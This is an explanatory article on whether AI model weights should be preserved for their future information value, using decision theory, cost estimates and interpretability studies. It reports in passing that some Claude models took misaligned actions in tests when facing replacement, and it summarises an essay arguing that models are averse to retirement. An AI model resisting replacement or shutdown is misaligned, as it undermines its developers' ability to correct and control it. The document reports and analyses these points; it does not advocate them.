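# Value of information as a reason to preserve AI systems from shutdown or deletion

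## What is lost when an AI system is shut down, retired or deleted

The value-of-information argument for preserving AI systems is that people should keep an AI system, or at least a copy they can run again, because they may later learn something useful from it. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better one can expect a decision to turn out if one learns something before making it. An AI system may contain knowledge that nobody has written down, or give a good analysis of a question that nobody has yet thought to ask it. Researchers may also want to study the system itself, as biologists return to a preserved specimen. Deletion permanently ends these possibilities and storage costs very little, so, on this argument, the developer should keep the copy.

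Suppose a company deletes a model in 2026, and in 2028 its engineers find a hidden fault in the model's successor. Knowing whether the older model had the same fault would help them work out which stage of training caused it. If the company had kept the older model, they could test it in an afternoon, but now they have to guess from old transcripts.

The value of the information lost does not depend on whether AI systems have interests of their own. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who could not take seriously the idea that a current model has morally relevant preferences about its own retirement but was still "at 100% in favor of archiving model weights".

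### Weights, running instances and conversations

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Large models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. These are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files, along with the right code and settings, can run the model again on suitable hardware as often as they like.

A running instance is a copy of the model's weights loaded into the memory of specialised chips (GPUs) to answer requests. A provider usually runs many instances at once. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so switching off an instance leaves the stored weight files intact.

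Each conversation also has its own state, which consists of the text so far and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that spares the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new word. The cache can get large enough to cause problems. Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, has a design that shrinks it about tenfold compared with the standard method, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputing centre Discoverer. But an instance can rebuild the cache from the text, so the text is the part worth saving.

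Companies keep that text under different rules from the weights. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that business customers of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, can now hold their prompts and responses on their own servers. This matters for preservation because an AI agent that spends three months on a laboratory project leaves its findings in its logs and notes, and these are lost if someone archives the weights but deletes the logs.

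### Four ways of ending a system's work

Pausing a run is the mildest act. Stopping the process erases the instance from the chips' memory, along with any unfinished computation and unsaved notes. Everything else can be restored fairly quickly by restarting. In Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a cloud company's guide to a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the model was answering requests eleven minutes after launch. A fresh instance that receives the saved text can carry on from there, though it may word things differently, since models normally choose words with some randomness. A pause therefore causes a delay, which matters only for information that goes stale, such as an answer that someone needs tonight and that may be worthless tomorrow.

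Retirement goes further: the developer withdraws a model from users, and may or may not go on storing the weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of the Claude models and their status, separates "deprecated" models, which still work but have an end date, from "retired" ones, to which all requests fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became deprecated on 30 September 2026 and retired on 30 November. (OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the word "shutdown" for the day on which requests start to fail. In the ordinary sense a shutdown only means stopping a system from running, whether or not anyone keeps its weights.)

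Retiring a model saves its developer money but creates problems for other people. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software changes that moved an application off a retired model, and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Human coders classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to something in production, so the 82% figure makes the disruption look worse than it was. The people who lost most had fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on their own data. The replacement made their tuned version useless, and their median fix added 693 lines of code, compared with 6 for applications that only sent prompts. The 693 figure is imprecise because there were only 62 fine-tuned cases. Outside researchers also lose the ability to compare the old model with new ones.

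The developer can reverse all of this as long as it has the weights and is willing to use them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o during the release of GPT-5, brought it back after paying users complained, and then set 13 February 2026 as the date for removing it from ChatGPT, with no change to API access at that point (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not promising the same for every later model.

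Some people object to retirement itself. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and that retiring them is disrespectful and bad for alignment. This argument is about how developers should treat models, so storing a copy of the model does not answer it. The informational case against retirement is much weaker. Retirement prevents discoveries that only outsiders would have made, which may be a fair amount, but the developer's staff can still query the model.

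A developer can also take the weights off every serving machine and keep them only in an archive, or "cold storage". Nobody can then query the model at short notice, even inside the company. Reviving it means fetching the files and finding hardware and software that will still run them. This is a chore after a few years and could become a real obstacle after a few decades, because chips and software libraries change. The weights are also not much use without the program that reads them, so a sensible archive includes the code and settings.

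Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights. Existing records survive, such as transcripts, test results and published papers, but nobody can ask the model new questions or examine its internals with tools invented later. The developer could train a similar model if it kept the data, but it would have to pay for the training again and would not normally get the same weights. Deletion is hardly possible for models whose weights are public. vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* points out that anyone can host such a model, so the developer's decisions don't affect it. The concern is about proprietary models, because one company may hold every copy.

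The possibility of learning more from an AI system is a reason not to delete it, but almost no reason to keep it running unless an answer cannot wait. An operator who shuts the system down and keeps its files can restart it next month and ask the same question.

### What keeping a model costs

The cost of storing a model's weights is easy to estimate. Developers typically store each parameter (a number in the weights) in one or two bytes, depending on the precision they want, so a trillion parameters fill one or two terabytes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $0.00099 per gigabyte per month for its cheapest archive, the price AWS (2019) announced when it opened the service. That price includes storing the data across at least three separate sites.

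| Model | Size of the weights | Archive cost per month | Archive cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | $0.99 | about $12 |
| 1 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 TB | $1.98 | about $24 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters, as released | 1.56 TB | $1.54 | about $19 |

As a check on the arithmetic, the chip maker AMD (2026) also puts the released files of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes. That is little more than half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot published the model in a compressed number format. Leading companies do not usually disclose the size of their closed models, but even a model ten times the size of those in the table would cost a few hundred dollars a year at most to store. These figures exclude retrieval fees, which are small, and the cost of security. Guarding a file that a foreign intelligence service would like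 to steal costs much more than storing it.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly linearly with the number of models served. This is because each model needs its own chips loaded with its weights, and those chips cost money even when nobody is using the model. vLLM's guide *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* gives 16 GPUs of one common type as the minimum for running a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter with long inputs. thezvi adds the labour of keeping every old model compatible with systems that keep changing, and admits to not knowing the total cost even to an order of magnitude.

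Hyperstack's guide describes running Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs for a total of $64 an hour. Running it continuously for a year at that rate would cost about $560,000, roughly 30,000 times the archive bill for the same model. The $64 is Hyperstack's "spot" price, the discounted rate for capacity that the provider can take back, and it covers one copy, while a popular service would need many. A large developer with its own data centres would presumably pay less per chip.

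The cost that matters most for the value of information lies between those two figures, because a developer can keep the weights in the archive and load them only when somebody has a question worth asking. At Hyperstack's rate, a ten-hour session costs $640. Most of what anyone could learn from an old model can be learned in such sessions, so the expense of serving it to the public is a poor reason to delete it.

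### Who has promised to keep what

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. The company said it wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and to be able to make past models available again. It called this a small and low-cost step.

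Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that retiring models has downsides. In tests, some Claude models had taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models. Researchers still have a lot to learn from past models. Most speculatively, the models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Only the reason about research is a value-of-information argument, and Anthropic might well have adopted the policy for the other reasons alone, so the policy is weaker evidence for that argument than it may seem.

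As worded, the promise also does not cover models that Anthropic trained but never put to serious use, or intermediate versions from a training run, though a failed experiment can be as instructive as a finished product. Along with the weights, Anthropic keeps a report on each model it deprecates, including a recorded interview in which staff ask the model about its development and use. These interviews take few resources and preserve some information, but only the answers to questions someone thought to ask at the time.

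Two months later the terms changed slightly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its models, makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. When the commitment first came out, thezvi had complained that it lasted only as long as the company and had suggested arranging for others to take over. A promise to try is much weaker than such an arrangement. In December 2026 the company's deprecations page still repeated the commitment and the hope of eventually making past models public again.

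No equivalent promise from another large developer is easy to find. Kim compared the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and noted a commitment to preserve weights only at Anthropic. The closest thing from OpenAI is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reproduces the post, which concerns one model and sets no terms. A developer later posted *Developer api/concern gpt-4* on OpenAI's public forum, asking the company only to disclose whether it preserves or deletes the weights of a model like GPT-4o when it withdraws it. OpenAI and Google may keep every model they have ever released, since at these prices they would have little reason to delete any, but without a public commitment nobody outside the companies can count on it.

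### The premises of the argument

The case for preservation is harder to make than cheap storage makes it seem. It depends on five premises, and a problem with any one of them weakens or defeats it.

1. The system holds useful information, or would yield some if people ran it or studied it.
2. The information could change a decision that somebody will actually face. A fact that would leave every choice as it was has no value in this sense, however interesting it may be.
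3. Nobody can get the information more cheaply elsewhere, for instance from a newer model, from saved transcripts or from a fresh experiment.
4. People can extract the information from the system and have good grounds for trusting it.
5. The expected value of the information exceeds the cost and the risk of keeping the system. Archiving a trillion-parameter model costs only about $12 to $24 a year, so nearly everything here turns on the risk, including the chance that someone steals the weights.

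## How decision theory values information and the chance to decide later

Decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing the average result a person can expect if she acts on her current beliefs with the average she can expect if she learns something first.

In a hypothetical example, a company has archived an old AI system. Its staff think there is a 10% chance that the system holds knowledge worth $100 million and a 90% chance that it holds nothing they can use. Reviving the system and studying it thoroughly would cost $20 million.

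| | Useful system (10%) | Useless system (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive and study | 80 | −20 | −10 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Studying the system without further information has an expected value of 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 20 = −10, so a company that expected to learn nothing more would not study it and would lose nothing by deleting it.

The 100 is a value of information from a different decision. Suppose, in the earlier case of a fault in a successor model, that the engineers know one of two training stages caused it, with even odds. Redoing a stage costs 200. If they guess, half the time they redo the wrong stage and then have to redo the other, so they expect to spend 300. If they can learn from the old system which stage was at fault, they spend 200, which saves them 100 on average. The same knowledge would be worth nothing if they had already decided to retrain the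 successor from scratch, or if they could get the answer free from another source.

### Perfect and imperfect information

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed these calculations for business problems, and the engineer Ronald Howard set out a general version in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Let a stand for an act, s for a state of the world, Pr(s) for the probability of that state and U(a, s) for the payoff of the act in that state. Someone who has to act without learning more can expect

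> V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s) U(a, s)

She averages each act's payoff over the possible states and picks the act with the highest average. If she will find out the true state first, she can pick the best act for each state separately. Before hearing the answer, she can expect

> V₁ = Σₛ Pr(s) maxₐ U(a, s)

The expected value of perfect information is V₁ − V₀. In the example, a company that first learns for certain whether the knowledge is there will study the system only if the answer is yes. So V₁ is 0.1 × 80 = 8, V₀ is 0, and perfect information is worth 8. Raiffa and Schlaifer also use "opportunity loss", the amount by which an act falls short of the best act for the true state. Leaving the system alone has an opportunity loss of 80 with probability 0.1, so its expected opportunity loss is also 8.

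Real tests make mistakes. If e is a test result and Pr(s | e) is the probability of a state once the result is in, then someone who will see the result before acting can expect

> V₂ = Σₑ Pr(e) maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s | e) U(a, s)

and the expected value of imperfect information is V₂ − V₀. Suppose that in a few years the company will have a test that passes 80% of useful systems and wrongly passes 10% of useless ones. The old system then has a 17% chance of passing (8% from being useful and passing, 9% from being useless and passing anyway). A pass raises the chance that it is useful from 10% to 8/17, or about 47%, and the company goes ahead with the study. A fail lowers the chance to about 2%, and the company leaves the system alone. The useful systems that pass contribute 0.08 × 80 = 6.4 and the useless ones that pass cost 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the test is worth 4.6.

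4.6 is also the most a risk-neutral company should pay for the test. *Net* value can easily be negative. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026), a paper on choosing which laboratory measurements to repeat, notes that the value of an individual measurement is never negative before costs, but the cost and delay may exceed it.

### Information that changes no decision

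With these numbers, studying the system is worthwhile only if the chance that it is useful is above 20%. A test therefore has value only if one of its results could raise the chance above that level. Suppose the test passed 40% of useless systems instead of 10%. A pass would then raise the chance of usefulness from 10% to only about 18%. The staff would learn something about the system, but no result would lead them to study it, so the test would be worth nothing.

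Even perfect information can be worthless. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* includes a proof that the gain from knowing the true state is zero if a single option is best in every state. For example, if studying the old system cost 120, more than the knowledge in it would be worth, nobody would study it even if the knowledge were certainly there, so there would be no reason to find out whether it was.

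The value of perfect information depends on how close the decision already is:

| Chance that the system is useful | Value with no further information | Value with perfect information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 70 | 72 | 2 |

The value of information peaks at 20%, where the company is indifferent between studying the system and leaving it alone. At 90%, the company would study the system anyway, so perfect information only saves it from occasionally wasting 20, but deleting the system would lose 72. The value of information accounts for the whole value of keeping the system only in the upper rows, where studying it without further information isn't worth the money. When people already have good reason to study a system, the case for keeping it is stronger, and most of that case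 does not depend on waiting to learn more.

### Good's theorem

None of the values in the last column is negative. This result is general, and philosophers usually credit it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a 1967 note. If information is free and the person receiving it will use it well, receiving it never lowers her expected utility (her average payoff, measured in whatever she cares about).

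Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a form that takes only a few lines. Write the value of acting now and the value of looking first side by side:

> Acting now: maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ Pr(s) Pr(e | s) U(a, s)
>
> Looking first: Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s) Pr(e | s) U(a, s)

The first line equals V₀. The extra sum over results makes no difference, because for any given state the probabilities of the results add up to 1. The second line is V₂, rewritten with Bayes's theorem, by which Pr(e) Pr(s | e) equals Pr(s) Pr(e | s). The two lines differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over results. Someone who acts now must pick one act for every result, while someone who looks first can pick a different act for each. The act she would have picked blindly is still available whatever the result, so she does at least as well on every term of the sum, and therefore in total. She does strictly better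 if some possible result would make another act better than her blind choice.

The result was proved before it got its current name. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson proved it in 1931, and Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s in two manuscript pages that he never published. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to cases where experience makes a claim more probable without settling it, as most evidence about an AI system would.

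The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The information is free. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that this rules out costs in time and lost opportunities as well as in money.
- Looking does not change the thing one is looking at. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the moment comes to use it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Stored weights have an advantage here, since researchers can test a copy and leave the original untouched.
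- The person will respond to the evidence correctly, will then choose the best act, and knows both of these things in advance. The theorem offers nothing to someone who expects to misread the result.
- The evidence is true, and the possible findings do not overlap.
- The person's choice of act does not alter the probabilities of the states.
- She can put a single number on each probability.

The fourth assumption is the most disputed. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with sixty unmarked positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one place, so if it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and she will lose because 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even number, she will bet on odd and lose that bet too. If she knows this beforehand,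 she should refuse to look, even though looking is free.

The fifth assumption fails in evidential decision theory, in which people judge an act partly by what it is a sign of. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand behind. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a chance to look inside first, because she knows she would then take both the box and the thousand whatever she saw, and that this is a sign that the box is empty. The guarantee also fails in some games between rivals, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, and *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) argues that more information can do harm where others act on it and failure is permanent.

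Philosophers disagree about how much these cases matter. A blog post called *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler, another philosopher, holds that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, so the information was never free. It is hard to see what that cost would be in the clock case, but that case depends on the contested view that people can have evidence without knowing what their evidence is. A company that gets a plain pass or fail from a test knows what its evidence is. For ordinary decisions about archived systems, the assumptions to worry about are the first and the third, that the information is free and that the people who get it will use it well.

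### Why a garbled report is never worth more than the original

The perfect test was worth 8 and the fallible one 4.6. Whatever the payoffs, the perfect test would be worth at least as much as the fallible one, because the fallible test is a garbled version of it. A garbled report is one that somebody could produce from the original by adding noise, without any further access to the truth. Suppose a clerk receives the perfect test's answer and writes "pass" 80% of the time when the answer is "useful" and 10% of the time when it is "useless". His reports are exactly as reliable as the fallible test.

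The statistician David Blackwell showed that no decision-maker can expect to do better with a report garbled by noise than with the original. Anyone who has the original could add the noise herself if it helped. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, counts one experiment as more informative than another if, for every possible decision, it allows any pattern of expected losses that the other allows. By this definition, an experiment is always more informative than a garbled version of itself. Conversely, if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this converse in 1951 for cases with two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving it for experiments with finitely many outcomes and then removes that restriction.

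Blackwell's result bears on whether saved transcripts can replace a deleted model. Someone who has the weights can ask the model the old questions again and get the same kind of answers, and can also ask new ones. The model's side of a transcript is therefore at best a garbled version of what the weights contain, and no decision could go better, on average, with the transcript alone than with the weights. But Blackwell's result leaves out the cost of getting the information, and reading a transcript is much cheaper than running an old model.

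Many pairs of tests can't be ranked without specifying the decision they will inform. Suppose a second test catches 95% of useful systems but wrongly passes 30% of useless ones. Neither test is a garbling of the other. If studying the system costs 20, keeping it is worth 4.6 with the first test and 2.2 with the second. If studying it costs only 5, false passes matter less, and keeping it is worth about 7.2 with the first test and 7.7 with the second.

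### Quasi-option value

Deletion complicates the question of how much it is worth to learn something before making a choice, because the company can delete the system at any time but cannot undo the deletion. If it waits for the test, it can still delete the system after seeing the result.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this kind of problem for developments that would permanently damage a natural environment, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A planner who compares development with preservation using today's best estimates, as if nobody would ever learn more, is too quick to develop. To correct the comparison, she has to add what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value to the value of preservation. This is the value of preserving if she will later learn more and act on it, minus the value of preserving if she will not.

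Keeping the old AI system is worth 0 if nothing more will be learned and 8 if a perfect test is to come, so the quasi-option value is 8, the same as the value of the information. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), a guide to evaluating large research facilities, reports that Conrad argued in 1980 that the two are equivalent. It also warns that economists sometimes confuse quasi-option value with "option value", which is what people will pay to ensure that something is available if they later want it. Option value usually depends on risk aversion, while quasi-option value requires only the prospect of learning something that could change the decision.

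The equivalence holds only on the assumption that the company keeps the system. Suppose storage and risk together reduce the value of keeping it by 6. The quasi-option value is still 8, but the prospect of the test makes the company only 2 better off, because without the test it would have deleted the system and avoided that loss of 6. Quasi-option value corrects the estimated value of keeping the system, but deletion can still be the better choice.

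Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies these ideas to automated decisions and argues that expected-value optimisation systematically undervalues keeping options open, because it treats a choice as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of a planner who ignores future learning, but not of expected value itself, since the 8 is an expected value. Li also cites the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compared an irreversible investment to exercising a financial option, because committing uses up the option and the benefits must cover that loss as well. By the same reasoning, saving a storage bill of 1 does not justify deleting the system, because the saving would have to exceed 8.

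The prospect of learning does not always favour the reversible choice. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that it does so for every kind of information only under a restricted class of preferences. This is because future information may also make the irreversible choice more valuable. That cannot happen in the example, since the company gets 0 after deleting the system, whatever it learns. But if deletion freed money for a new experiment, and the test would make that experiment much more productive, the prospect of the test would be a reason to delete.

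Quasi-option value is hard to estimate, and some analysts leave it out. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) discusses a study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The study used the term for the benefits of future discoveries and set them at zero because nobody could measure them. The paper offers the World Wide Web as a counterexample, since nobody foresaw its usefulness when CERN was running its previous collider. For the LHC, zero is at least a cautious assumption, because the study also counted other benefits. An archived model that nobody is using may have no other benefits, in which case setting its quasi-option value at zero would make any storage cost a reason to delete it.

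### The break-even risk

The value of the information still has to cover storage and the chance of theft. Suppose that storing the old system and guarding it costs 1 over the whole period, and that the loss would be 1,000 if someone stole it. If p is the probability of theft, keeping the system is worth the value of information, minus 1, minus 1,000p. Deleting it is worth 0. The break-even risk is the value of p at which the two are equal:

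> break-even risk = (value of information − storage cost) / loss

With a perfect test to come, it is (8 − 1) / 1,000 = 0.7%. With the fallible test it is (4.6 − 1) / 1,000 = 0.36%. If the probability of theft is higher than that, the company should delete the system. (Where studying the system would pay even without a test, the top line should contain the full value of keeping it, such as the 40 or 72 in the earlier table.)

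These percentages cover the whole time until the company decides what to do with the system. If that takes ten years, 0.7% comes to about 0.07% a year. Spending more on security can also make a system worth keeping when it otherwise wouldn't be. At a theft risk of 0.6%, keeping the system for the fallible test is worth 4.6 − 1 − 6 = −2.4. If spending another 2 on security would cut the risk to 0.1%, keeping the system would be worth 4.6 − 3 − 1 = 0.6.

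The answer depends heavily on the initial guess about how likely the system is to be useful. If that chance is 5% instead of 10%, the perfect test is worth 4 and the break-even risk falls from 0.7% to 0.3%. This change affects the fallible test far more, because there are fewer useful systems to catch and slightly more useless ones to pass by mistake. The fallible test is then worth 3.2 − 1.9 = 1.3, and its break-even risk falls from 0.36% to 0.03%. Few people could say with confidence whether an old model has a 5% or a 10% chance of holding something valuable, so a break-even risk based on such a guess is only a rough guide.

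### Is preservation a dominant strategy?

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that preserving information, whether biological, cultural or technological, is the dominant strategy under uncertainty, which would make these estimates unnecessary. Its argument is that nobody can fully calculate the future value of any piece of information, and that destroying information is irreversible, whereas preserving it leaves the option to use it or discard it later.

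If that were right, the break-even risk would be beside the point. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Nobody needs probabilities to choose a dominant option, which is why the claim is so attractive. But a single case in which keeping does worse is enough to refute it, and the example contains three, even with a perfect test:

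| Case | Keep | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, not stolen | 79 | 0 |
| Useless, not stolen | −1 | 0 |
| Useful, stolen | −921 | 0 |
| Useless, stolen | −1,001 | 0 |

Keeping the system does better only in the first row, so it is not a dominant choice. Leaving theft aside, it is a good bet because its expected value is 7, even though it loses money nine times out of ten.

The post is right that someone who can still use or discard something has more choices than someone who has already destroyed it. Extra choices do no harm if keeping them is free and safe. Here, keeping the system costs 1 and exposes it to theft. Theft is irreversible, as deletion is, and it takes away the choice to delete the system completely, because the company can delete its own copy but not the thief's.

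Even information that is free and safe to gather can leave someone worse off than not knowing. Pettigrew gives the case of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. She would stay in, since going out averages 7. If she learns that it is not raining, going out averages 10, so she goes. If it is windy, she then gets 6 instead of 8. The information is still worth having, because she averages about 9.3 with it and 8 without it. Good's theorem applies only to this average.

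The post lists several examples of apparently useless knowledge that turned out to be important, including number theory, which became the basis of modern cryptography, and general relativity, which GPS depends on. The examples show that this can happen but not how likely it is, because the list leaves out all the knowledge that people preserved and never used.

The author's appeal to radical uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities, also rules out using Good's theorem, which would have helped the argument. The theorem requires definite probabilities, and Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise, at least on the plausible rules for how such people should decide. Some decision rules need no probabilities, but they do not reliably favour preservation either. One is to choose the option whose worst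 case is least bad. This favours deletion, whose worst case is 0, over keeping the system, whose worst case is −1,001. Another is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the gap between what one got and what the other choice would have brought. If theft were impossible, this rule would favour keeping the system, because the company's largest possible regret would be 1 for keeping and 79 for deleting. If theft is possible, the largest regret for keeping rises to 1,001, and the rule favours deletion.

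## What the system must know for the argument to work

An archived AI system can supply information in two ways. Its weights may contain something it learned in training, such as a pattern in hospital records that no doctor has noticed. Or someone may run it on new material, such as next year's hospital records, and get a new analysis.

The distinction matters because any system of similar ability could analyse next year's records, but the unnoticed pattern is available only from a system that learned from similar records or from someone willing to study those records directly.

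The first four premises of the argument for preservation must hold for both kinds of information, but the same premise may be easy to meet for one kind and hard for the other.

| Premise | Knowledge already in the weights | Analysis from a future run |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Uncertain until someone looks | Likely, if the question is within the system's abilities |
| It bears on a decision | Often unclear | Usually, since someone had a reason to ask |
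| It is not replaceable | Depends on what the system learned from | Rarely, once better systems exist |
| People can extract it | Often difficult | Easy, since the system writes it out |

In the worked example, the company gave the old system a 10% chance of holding usable knowledge worth $100 million. A figure this low can come from moderate odds on each condition. If existence, relevance and extraction are independent and each has a 46% chance, all three hold about 10% of the time. How much of the $100 million the company would lose then depends on how easily it could replace the knowledge.

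### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best evidence that a trained system can hold knowledge that people lack, and that people can extract it, comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its neural network for concepts that human players use and found many of them, so AlphaZero had largely rediscovered on its own things people already knew.

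Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what was left over. AlphaZero picks its moves by combining the network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and some that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at every step. They then looked for a vector v that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one throughout:

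> minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity t moves into the preferred line and the rejected line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours vectors with few non-zero entries, which are more likely to capture a single idea. Nobody has to name the idea in advance, so the method can find concepts that people have no word for.

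The researchers rejected most of the vectors found this way. To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions in which two versions of it, 75 Elo rating points apart, chose different moves. To test whether each concept could be taught, they took an early version of the network that rarely agreed with AlphaZero on positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A comparison with grandmasters' games eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, because patterns from human play accounted for those concepts too well. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survive.

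Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
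| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's cover, then retreated it to that square. The weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work, and without it White would be lost.

Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on 8, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. The simplest calculation across the 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven. Each grandmaster also had a different set of concepts, and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions. The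 players may just have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

Besides AlphaZero's final weights, the study needed the search program, a large collection of games and earlier versions of the network from the same training run. Anthropic's preservation promise would not cover those earlier versions, so an archive that kept only what the promise covers could not support the same study of a Claude model.

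### Recovering scientific knowledge

Researchers have also begun to recover scientific ideas from trained models, though these are harder to check than chess ideas, which a strong program can test by playing them out.

*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes a geometric structure inside scGPT, a model of single-cell biology, that follows the development of blood cells. The researchers turned this structure into a small algorithm that works without the model. They believe it is the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) by studying its internals. Deleting the original model loses much less once its knowledge has been extracted in this form.

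In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a model trained on clinical data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", each ideally matching a recognisable concept. An automated system then described the features in medical terms and tested whether they predicted disease. The features recovered established relationships in liver, kidney and heart disease and in cancer, and most of these held up in separate groups of patients across three sites.

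The knowledge was "established", which is a problem for the preservation argument because doctors already had it. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that nobody can check a new finding against a known answer, so the fair test of a tool is whether it rediscovers what people already know. The best-confirmed recoveries are therefore of replaceable knowledge. A new claim from an archived model would start as a hypothesis, and someone would have to pay for the experiment to test it. In the worked example, that cost belongs in the $20 million for reviving and studying the system.

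*From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes the record as mixed, with promising results from protein models and more cautionary ones from single-cell models, including scGPT. It also argues that interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, explains the model and not the world. A model might predict disease from a quirk of one hospital's scanner, and even a perfectly accurate account of the model would then describe the scanner rather than the disease. Testing the model on patients from other hospitals, as Holland and colleagues did, is a reasonable answer, but it requires data from outside the model.

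### Knowledge that a model does not report

People can ask a language model what it knows, but its answers understate what it has learned. *From Storage to Access* (2026) calls a model's standard output a lower bound on what it encodes, since a fact can be in the weights without appearing in the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures the gap by comparing how well two kinds of score rank possible answers to factual questions, one computed from the model's internal activity and the other from what it expresses outwardly. Across three models, the internal score revealed 40% more knowledge on average.

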